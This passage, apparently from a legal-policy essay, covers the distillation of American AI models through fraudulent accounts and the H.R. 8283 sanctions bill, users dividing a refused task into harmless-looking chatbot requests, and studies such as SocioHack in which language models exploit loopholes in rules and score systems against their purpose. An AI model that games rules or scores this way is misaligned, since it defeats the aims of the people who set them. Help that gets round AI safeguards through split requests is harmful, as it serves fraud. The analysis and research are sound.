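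The distillers' false identities could change this. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website open to the public to extract protected records. Sokhansanj thinks the same reasoning could cover a distiller that gets back in with false accounts or through a proxy after an AI company has cut it off.

*Cuomo* fits best where the distiller uses somebody else's account. It fits less well where the distiller opens a new account under an invented name, because the company accepts almost any paying customer and the distiller then sees only what other customers see. An earlier ban would make the prosecutor's case much stronger, because a distiller who returns under a false identity after being banned knows that the permission has ended. CNAS points out that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire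 fraud, which does not depend on how a court reads "authorized access".

All these claims are hard to enforce abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The suit was over fake sexual images, not distillation, and the defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. According to CNAS, such services can also dissolve and reappear under another company name.

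### One customer behind thousands of accounts

A judge could easily treat the accounts as one customer under the end result test, because there is good evidence of a single plan. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also matched MiniMax's traffic to that company's published plans for new products. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The mutual interdependence test fits slightly less well, because a training set is still useful with a tenth of its answers missing.

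Answers bought through a reseller are still attributable to the laboratory that ordered them, because the laboratory is in much the same position as the company that sold its building through the Millers in *Court Holding*. But resellers also have other customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests, and CNAS counted over 50,000 sales by the largest reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms. Many of those buyers presumably wanted help with code or a translation. A court could attribute to a laboratory only the part of a network's traffic that the laboratory ordered.

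Seeing the whole campaign in time to stop it is harder, because a laboratory can spread its requests across several American developers and the cloud companies that also host their models. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Each company therefore sees only part of the campaign, like the three banks that each received $9,000. Banks send their reports to one Treasury office, but AI companies have no equivalent. They also hesitate to share information, because American competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. The group that employs Just Security's contributor has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. CNAS proposes a shared database of coded fingerprints, which would let companies find matching prompts without showing each other the text.

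The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, a business testing a product with thousands of similar prompts could get worse answers without learning why.

### How much capability is transferred

Whether distillation amounts to taking a model depends partly on how much of the model's ability ends up in the copy. The White House memorandum, as quoted by Defense One (2026), concedes that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They can still be much better than they would have been without distillation.

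To show the scale of the extraction, CNAS cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It compares them with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS writes that even split three ways, the extracted tokens exceed that dataset by orders of magnitude.

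The arithmetic does not support this. A third of the total is about 8 to 21 times the size of the dataset, and the laboratories did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the dataset CNAS compares them with, while MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to at least 120 billion.

Sokhansanj points out the same gap. DeepSeek made by far the least use of Claude, yet its models are among the strongest in China, which suggests that distilling Claude was not the main reason for its success. This argument is weaker if the September advisory is right that DeepSeek also distilled several other American companies' models, because nobody has published a count for those.

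Better evidence is hard to get. CNAS reports that Epoch AI measured some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular tests. To measure the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled material. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that is not public. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive, because Chinese models might do relatively well at coding and science either because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies invested in them.

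CNAS also argues that experienced companies would not go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help. That is convincing evidence that it helps, but not of how much. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the answers, but not how far behind they would be without them.

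There is less evidence about safeguards. Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build in, such as refusals to help with biological weapons, but it reports no tests. The prediction is plausible because a student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training material includes refusals, and a laboratory collecting answers about code has little reason to gather any. Distillation also doesn't copy separate filters that check a model's prompts and replies. But the new developer can add its own safeguards, as it could to a model built without distillation. If it doesn't, that is its choice, though distillation may have made the unprotected model more capable.

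Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and how it affects safeguards. The public might not see the results. In June, US senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

### Is distillation theft in substance?

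Supporters of sanctions often call distillation theft. American companies spend heavily on keeping their weights secret so that rivals cannot get their models' capabilities without doing the work. Distillation gives a rival many of those capabilities without access to the weights. On this view, the form of the copying should not matter, whether the rival copied the weights or millions of the model's answers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, similarly argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy enough chips to train their own advanced models get around the export controls by distilling American ones.

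Substance over form is hard to apply here because it looks at what really happened, and nobody copied the weights. The owner still has its model and can sell access to it. The distiller has a different model, with different weights and weaker performance, and the distiller or its reseller usually paid for the answers. Under *Grove*, a court may combine real steps but not invent new ones. To call this the theft of a model, a judge would have to invent the copying of the weights, which is what distinguishes theft from learning.

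These doctrines also require that the law already impose a duty. Trade secret law forbids taking secrets improperly, but not becoming as good as their owner. The export rules restrict particular goods and technology. CNAS, which wants tougher rules, acknowledges that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat answering prompts over a network as supplying a controlled item. A laboratory that obtains answers instead of chips may defeat the purpose of the chip controls, but the controls contain no word that a court could stretch to cover an answer.

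It is more accurate to say that the laboratories obtained a service by deception after its owner had refused to sell it to them. That is wrongful enough to punish. The deception also explains why the false names matter so much, and why Lee, in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, considers the legal stakes to depend on how the distiller gained access and which limits applied.

If using a model's answers for training were itself theft, the label would cover people who never lied, and it would apply to American companies too. Elon Musk testified in his case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Sokhansanj worries that a definition of theft written for Chinese laboratories would spread to private lawsuits between American competitors and help the largest companies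 keep smaller ones out.

In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses the US government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers. It argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception that lets people use a work without permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". Eight days later, US security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers.

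The government has a partial answer to Klaassen's objection. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, and it does not excuse using a false identity to get into a service. The two positions are therefore compatible if the complaint is about fraudulent access. They conflict if the complaint is that the laboratories learned from work that others had paid for, because the publishers say the same about OpenAI. The publishers arguably have the better claim, because their articles have human authors and are protected by copyright. The objection is therefore most damaging to people who insist on calling distillation theft.

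### Sanctions under H.R. 8283

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would do more about distillation than any other bill. Two representatives introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Just Security's contributor thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of that bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). H.R. 8283 was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

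As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks", and would require a public list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add entities that continued the attacks, and affiliates they own at least 50% of, to the list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The president could also freeze the attackers' American property.

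Under the definition, an attacker must extract a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed an access control, used fraudulent credentials, or broken a term that specifically forbids training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the requests and from the use of several accounts, which is essentially the evidence Anthropic used.

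The Just Security contributor argues that only the government can make distillation unprofitable, because a laboratory that loses some accounts loses little. Leaving sanctions to the president's discretion would give American diplomats something to bargain with, but the government has already traded away one measure against evasion, the affiliates rule, for concessions on other matters. Licence restrictions alone might not help much, since American companies could probably keep answering a listed laboratory's prompts. CNAS therefore wants an emergency order forbidding this. Freezing a laboratory's property would have more effect, but could disrupt American businesses that have built products on its freely available models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not restricted any Chinese laboratory's purchases over distillation.

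Sokhansanj would rather target illegitimate access than distillation itself. Under this proposal, the government would help companies share information about fraudulent accounts, protect them from competition law when they do, and bring computer-misuse cases where the facts support them. It would adopt stronger measures only if there were evidence that distillation creates a real safety risk. This approach would not restrict ordinary distillation, but it would do little about a laboratory in Beijing that ignores American courts. Sanctions are better suited to that problem, and Congress could limit them to fraudulent access.

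H.R. 8283 is broader than that, because breaking a term against training is enough by itself. The bill also counts any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", whichever country they come from:

| Conduct | Breach of contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | H.R. 8283 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American start-up trains on answers under its own name, although the terms forbid it | Yes | Probably not | Outside the sanctions |
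| A French start-up does the same | Yes | Probably not | Covered |
| A Chinese laboratory returns under false names after a ban | Yes, if it accepted the terms | Strongest case | Covered |
| A Chinese laboratory obtains answers through a reseller's false accounts | By the reseller, and by the laboratory if the reseller acted for it | Possible | Covered |
| A Chinese laboratory trains on another Chinese laboratory's open model, which was itself distilled from Claude | No | No | Outside |

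The result in the second row is hard to justify. The French start-up used its own name and paid its bills, but it could face American sanctions because of a clause that a private company wrote and can change at any time. The bill would also miss the case in the last row. Once one laboratory has distilled an American model and published the result, others can learn from it without deceiving anyone.

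The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) relays a proposal to limit the bill to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and the systematic extraction of capabilities. The bill would then no longer cover the French start-up, but it would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described. The report also relays a call for the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone it names, which would make the government rely less on accusations by the accused companies' competitors.

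A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

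## Judging a forbidden task divided into permitted requests

The distillation campaigns spread one project over thousands of accounts. One person with one account can do something similar by asking a model for a forbidden task in parts that each look acceptable. People have already pursued harmful projects through requests of this kind, including the state-sponsored group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A court may have to decide whether such a user has broken a law or a contract. That question is separate from whether the provider, the company that runs the model for its customers, was required to consider the requests together, because a user can be guilty even if no provider could have noticed.

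### An appeal the hospice knew nothing about

Suppose Daniel wants to raise money in the name of a local hospice and keep the money himself. He tells a chatbot his plan and asks for an appeal letter, and the chatbot refuses. Over the next week he asks it for a short history of the hospice, a fundraising letter with blanks for the names, a thank-you note, and a polite reply to someone who asks whether an appeal is genuine. The chatbot helps with all four. Priya, who volunteers for the hospice, makes the same four requests with the hospice's permission.

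Under the binding commitment test, Daniel's requests would count as separate, because nothing obliged him to make the second after the first. The same is true of almost every user, so the test is no use for judging divided tasks.

The end result test depends on whether the user intended the requests from the outset as parts of one plan. The refused request is the best evidence that he did, since it describes the whole project. The timing of the requests and the way the answers fit together are further evidence. Without the refused request, the case for a single plan would be much weaker.

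Mutual interdependence is harder to show. A history of the hospice is useful to anyone curious about it, and any fundraiser could use a letter with blanks. Only the reply to a doubtful donor makes little sense without an appeal. Each answer tends to be useful without the others, as the separate options on land were in *Klauer*, so this test will often miss a real plan.

Priya's requests belong to one plan too. Joining the steps shows that there was a single project, but not that the project was a fraud. In a tax case the judge already knows what the plan produced, such as a sale on which nobody paid tax. Here the difference between Daniel and Priya is mostly outside the chat:

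| Fact | What it suggests | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier request for the whole task, which the chatbot refused | One plan from the start, and a dishonest one | The provider, if it keeps refused requests |
| Answers that fit together, with the same blanks and details | One project, honest or not | The provider |
| A different account for each request, without an ordinary reason | A wish to hide the connection | The provider, if it can link the accounts |
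| A new bank account in a name like the hospice's | A plan to keep the money | The bank, and later the police |
| No permission from the hospice | Fraud | The hospice |

### What the user is liable for

Dividing the task gives Daniel little protection in criminal law. To convict him of mail fraud, an American prosecutor has to prove that he took part in a scheme to defraud and used the mail to carry it out. How he wrote the letters doesn't matter. His conversations with the chatbot are evidence of his intent, just as saved drafts would be, and the prosecutor can read them together without any special doctrine.

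*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that involve AI systems, calls the case of a criminal user legally straightforward unless the system commits a bigger crime than the user intended, or an unrelated one. If Daniel told an AI agent to find likely donors and it broke into the hospice's database, he might not be liable for the break-in.

If he stops before posting anything, the charge would be attempt. American courts generally require an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Four conversations would probably count as mere preparation, but 200 stamped envelopes and a bank account in the hospice's name would come much closer to a substantial step. For the gravest harms, legislatures sometimes punish preparation itself. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, for example, makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism with the intention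 of committing one or helping someone else to do so.

Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so Daniel cannot conspire with a chatbot, which is not a person. Daniel and a friend could both be guilty if they agreed on the plan and made two requests each, but the friend would not be guilty if she thought the appeal was real. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing blame through AI systems, also considers users' intent in an example about infringement. Users who knowingly exploit a flaw in the system have the intent needed for serious blame, but those who make an innocent request do not.

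A breach of contract is easier to establish. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products for fraud, however the user words the requests. It also forbids intentionally bypassing their guardrails and coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. The usual consequence is a warning, a restriction or the loss of the account.

People can also breach the term about guardrails without doing anything else wrong. A novelist, for example, may breach it by rewording a refused request to get a convincing scene about a swindler. The policy does state that encountering a block is not in itself a sign of a violation, which matters because models also refuse harmless requests.

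### Whether the provider must add requests together

Banks have to add up a day's connected cash deposits and report suspected structuring. No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to put a comparable duty on providers.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, lists duties that California's SB 53 places on developers. Those duties leave a developer largely free to choose how it detects misuse. But if a large developer's published safety plan promises to look for dangerous patterns across a user's conversations, the state can enforce that promise. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise less in their plans.

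According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the EU's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce risks but leaves the details to a code of practice. The code lists monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, but it contains no instruction for providers to judge a user's requests together.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists what a developer's safety framework must cover, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The list does not mention related requests. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk could help a developer that ignores how requests are related, because it covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available" and excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

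Suppose a user collects twenty answers from a model, each of which is in some textbook, although nobody has published them together. The developer could argue that each answer falls outside the definition, but "assistance" is better read as everything the user received, because the bill's test is whether the model would materially contribute to deaths or damage. A court could adopt that reading without adding words to the bill, much as the judges in *Hurstwood* interpreted "entitled to possession".

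The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, but clause 12 is headed "Proactive search of content not required". The bill defines content used to bully a child as "content, or an aggregate of content", while its definitions of terrorism content and content that incites violence do not mention an aggregate. A court would probably infer that Parliament knew how to write an aggregation rule and wanted one only for bullying.

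According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, a chatbot would also have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expressed an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury. Someone who divides a task usually takes care not to express such an intention.

Some providers look for patterns across messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern "within a long conversation—or across conversations" suggests something worse. It describes looking for such patterns as part of the company's safety work, but it mainly discusses violence and self-harm.

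A court could also hold a provider liable for negligence. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, suggests that responsibility may shift towards a user who circumvents reasonable safeguards, while the company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate. The court would then have to decide whether a filter that checks each request separately is still reasonable once the provider knows that people divide tasks.

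A 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate and later amended, set a test for causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". A provider could say that no single answer did that, but it would find this harder to say of all the answers together. In product liability, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes, the injured person must also prove that nobody substantially altered the product after its sale. This requirement may protect the developer of a jailbroken model, meaning one that a user has tricked into ignoring its restrictions. It protects the developer less when a user merely asks a series of ordinary questions, because the model is then working as designed.

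If the law relies on negligence alone, a provider may prefer not to look across conversations, because a court may later blame it for ignoring what it learned. The duty to report suspicious transactions discourages banks from choosing not to look, because it also covers what a bank has reason to suspect.

A bank's task is simpler because the law can set the total that matters, and two deposits of $9,000 make $18,000. Requests for a history of a hospice and a thank-you note have no comparable sum, so a legislature could not simply copy the banking rule and change the threshold.

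### Ninety true alarms and ten thousand false ones

Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms when the conduct is this rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million users are dividing a forbidden task, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (0.1% of 9,999,900), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. It would also miss 10 of the 100 users.

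If the provider suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would suspend about 111 innocent users for each guilty one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one user in a thousand to about one in 111,000.

The usual answer is to review in stages and save serious consequences for the last stage. In the system OpenAI describes, automated tools flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal enforcement decisions.

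Suppose that staff recognise 90% of the true cases and clear 99% of the false ones, and that investigators then recognise 90% and clear 95%:

| Stage | Users dividing a forbidden task | Other users | Share of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Staff review | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |
| Investigation | 73 | About 5 | About 94% |

The improvement is large, but at fifteen minutes per conversation, the staff would spend about 2,500 hours reading conversations, nearly all of them innocent. The figures assume that each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'. In practice, a reviewer who reads Priya's four requests has the same information the detector had and may well be wrong for the same reason. The last stages improve the result mainly when they add new information, such as from a call to the hospice.

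A provider can also start with a smaller group. Suppose 20,000 users recently asked for a whole forbidden task and were refused, and 80 of the 100 dividers are among them. With the same error rates, the detector would raise 72 true alarms and about 20 false ones. It would probably do worse in this group, since many people innocently reword a refused request. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent users, it would raise about 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. The method misses dividers careful enough never to ask for the whole task.

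The figure of 100 is invented, and providers do not publish the real one. A study by Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it did not count everyone who misused its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that the methods in its November 2025 report had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also warned that its cases were not typical misuse. Both suggest that misuse is growing but still rare among ordinary users, and false alarms outnumber true ones most heavily when misuse is rare.

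### Requests that no single provider sees

Daniel could have put two of his questions to one company's chatbot and two to another's. Each company would then have seen only half of the project, and neither half looks suspicious. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only the use of its own models, and said it had notified the authorities and industry partners about the group.

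A bill in Congress would make such exchanges easier. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, says the bill would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith without breaching competition law. The attorney general could seek an injunction against a company that abused the exemption. The bill, modeled on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, would permit sharing but not require it.

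Sharing of this kind works best against attackers who have already been identified, because a company can pass on their account details or payment records. It does much less against a divided task that nobody has noticed. A company has no reason to tell its rivals about a question it considers harmless, and sending them every question as a precaution would cause an enormous loss of privacy.

Sharing cannot cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because no provider can add up their requests. A legal duty would therefore reach only the users of hosted models. It could still be worthwhile as long as hosted models are better at the most dangerous tasks, but it would become less useful as downloadable models caught up.

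### Privacy and legitimate research

A provider that wants to connect requests has to keep every user's conversations, even those of users who have done nothing suspicious, link them to a person and search them for patterns. In the worked example, staff would read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to find 90 guilty ones. Many of those innocent people would have told the chatbot things they had told nobody else.

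Canadians have debated what a provider should do after finding something worrying. Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, some employees had urged the company to alert the police. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) recounts that the company decided against it because it did not think the account showed an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously injure someone.

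CIPPIC objects that companies make these decisions without public accountability, because no clear law sets out when they should report. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a duty to report clear threats and for independent experts to decide hard cases. Geist replies that liability for failing to report private conversations creates its own risks.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds a practical objection. The police in Tumbler Ridge knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chat. A company facing penalties for not reporting would report ambiguous conversations to protect itself, leaving the police to find the missing context. The objection is even stronger for divided tasks, in which the user has said nothing threatening. Independent experts would help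 interpret ambiguous wording, but they could not see the bank account either.

Constitutional law may also limit compulsory searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement to Parliament on the bill's effect on rights, explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a court might treat a provider as the government's agent if a statute forced it to search. The American law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring online companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

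The comparison with banks is weak on privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records of their transactions, but a court could easily regard a long conversation with a chatbot as more like a private letter.

Assessing requests together can also block legitimate researchers, who routinely divide large tasks and often work on dangerous subjects. A vaccine researcher's series of questions may closely resemble a weapon maker's. Anthropic has added safeguards to its latest models that restrict biological research with possible uses in weapons, according to a September 2026 news report carried by the broadcaster WDBO. Such safeguards would probably stop more researchers if they applied to requests taken together.

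Anthropic offers verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Verification gives a reviewer evidence of who is asking and why, which the conversation lacks. In the hospice example, the equivalent would be checking that Priya really is a volunteer. But students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than people at a university or a company, and all applicants have to give up some privacy to prove their work is legitimate.

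## Judging a loophole that an AI system found

In the cases so far, somebody wanted to get around a rule and chose a way to do it. An AI system can also find a loophole that nobody asked it to look for. A company might tell the system to cut costs and obey the law, and receive a plan that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. A judge would then have to decide what the arrangement was for, although no person designed it.

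### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether this can happen without any instruction to cheat. Their simulation, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. They built 32 from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, by removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

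A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads one set of rules, its role and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes six plans. It is told to aim for a high score but not told to look for loopholes. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each plan involves, simulates their effects and adds up the points. Training then makes the first model more likely to write plans like the high-scoring ones. Whenever a plan successfully exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch to the rules in ordinary language, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing. Over ten rounds, the model writes sixty plans.

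On average, the plans matched 61.25% of the historical amendments, where a match means that a plan used a gap the amendment later closed. Of the successful plans, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. The early patches to the drug patent rules followed the historical order. The first limited a drug maker to one automatic 30-month delay of a generic rival, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, a practice that the U.S. Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resemble bills that Congress has not passed.

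Liu and colleagues also ran five of the rule systems for 100 rounds. Most scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing, reaching a total of 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. Later plans often kept the same mechanism and changed only enough to comply with the latest patch, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips after each new limit.

The researchers compared training with three ways of using the same model untrained, each with the same budget of sixty plans:

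| Method | Historical amendments matched | Successful plans that matched one | Planted loopholes found | Found in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the scores | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sixty plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated requests, with patches added | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

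Liu and colleagues emphasise what training adds, but the table shows that the model found more than half of the historical loopholes without it, when simply asked for sixty high-scoring plans. In the invented worlds, asking this way did better than training. A company could therefore run into this problem with an ordinary model that nobody has trained on its business. Four other open models matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments after the same training.

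The models may have reproduced some of the historical loopholes from their training data, because news reports and policy documents had already described them. The invented worlds partly control for this, and the trained model still found about half of the loopholes that the researchers had planted there.

The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when asked outright to hack the system, but almost never when asked for a high score. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by twenty delayed the first loophole but did not much reduce the total. When the researchers asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

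### A language model as regulator and judge

Gemini 3 Flash both simulated the effects of the plans and decided which plans matched which amendments. On a sample of 100 pairs, its matching agreed with human labels 93 times. The two human labellers agreed on only 83 of the pairs before a third person settled their differences, so the matching is hard for people too. The simulation was less reliable, with both human checkers accepting its reading of a plan in 52 of 64 cases.

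A model can also earn points by exploiting quirks of the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. To test for this, the researchers asked the model to guess which of two plans would score higher, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only weak evidence against such exploitation, because training can reinforce a habit that raises the score even if the model cannot predict that it will.

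A plan that matches an amendment would not necessarily have held up in court, and the researchers report no legal review of the plans. They also count a plan that matches no amendment as an error in one measure and a new discovery in another, so nobody knows how many of the "new" loopholes are real.

Their airline example shows the difficulty. The model's plan used hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects at the real destination and gets off there. It also advised keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments. But travellers leave out the account so that the airline won't notice, and concealment separates evasion from avoidance. A court might see parts of this "compliant" plan as an ordinary breach of contract that the traveller tried to hide. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a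 mechanism, not a measurement of damage.

### Searching tax law on purpose

Other researchers have built tools to find loopholes so that governments can close them. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated some American, European and other tax and company rules into code. Their program then tried many ways for an American company to arrange its subsidiaries and patent licences across several countries. Every complete arrangement earned the same revenue, so profit after tax should have been roughly the same too. A sharp jump in that profit suggested a loophole.

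The program recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. Like the economic substance test, it looks for arrangements that change only the tax. However, the researchers knew the answer in advance and chose which rules to encode. They also found that language models were not yet good enough at translating law into code, which is the main obstacle to searching a whole tax system this way.

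Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, skipped the translation. For each of 36 known tax schemes, they gave two models only the legal texts, the background facts and the goal. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 schemes written by OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. In it, an investment fund makes two offsetting bets. The taxpayer takes most of the loss on one, and other investors, who have meanwhile put in more money, take most of the gain on the other. The expert's full marks meant that the scheme worked under the legal texts in the prompt. But in a later article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers wrote that it would probably lose in court, as Mrs Gregory's plan did.

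The models also accepted too many bad schemes. When the researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work, Claude 4 still rated 20 of the 36 as viable and OpenAI's o3 rated 12 as viable. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better at both inventing schemes and rejecting bad ones.

There is little evidence yet about real companies. Liu and Wang found in *Two Birds with One Stone* that Chinese firms that had adopted more AI also avoided more tax. But these firms may differ from others in many other ways, and the study does not show that AI found their tax avoidance schemes.

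### Whose purpose counts

A language model can identify the purpose of a request and still exploit a loophole in it when given a conflicting goal. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes tests in which models were told to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of the objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. The tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva argues in Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) that language models will produce the "technically perfect sham" because they cannot recognise a law's purpose. The risk is real, but the Llama result makes that explanation doubtful.

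That goal came from the researchers. A court would also look for the purpose of a person or company, because an AI system is not a legal person. Suppose a furniture importer tells an AI agent to raise the company's after-tax profit and stay within the law. The agent sets up two companies, runs a series of offsetting trades between them and saves $1 million in tax. The finance director approves a one-page summary without asking what the trades are for.

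The importer might argue that it never had a tax purpose for the trades, since it hardly knew about them. Under the second part of the American test in section 7701(o), this does not help, because the taxpayer needs a substantial purpose apart from tax and the importer cannot name one. British law asks what it would be reasonable to conclude about the purpose of the arrangements, so it makes little difference who or what designed them. The importer's ignorance is a much better defence where the law requires an intention to evade:

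| What the rule asks | Example | Effect if an AI agent devised the scheme alone |
|---|---|---|
| Did the taxpayer have a substantial purpose apart from tax? | Second part of section 7701(o) | Having no purpose at all fails the test |
| What does the arrangement itself suggest about its purpose? | Britain's general anti-abuse rule | Little or none |
| Did the person mean to evade? | US ban on structuring cash | No offence until a person has that intention |
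| Does the total pass a threshold? | Compute count in California's SB 53 | None, since purpose is not part of the count |

An AI agent might, for instance, deposit a shop's takings in amounts just below $10,000 without the owner's knowledge. Nobody could then be convicted under the structuring ban. But the owner could be if they noticed the pattern, understood that it avoided the bank's reporting requirement and told the agent to carry on.

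Some tests for joining separate steps are also easier to apply than others when an AI system found the loophole. The end result test is hard to apply if the parties intended no particular result. The mutual interdependence test is easier, because the importer's trades would have been pointless without one another. The agent's working notes could help with both tests. A judge could read them much like a planning memo, but with more caution, because the reasons a model writes down do not always match what produced its answer.

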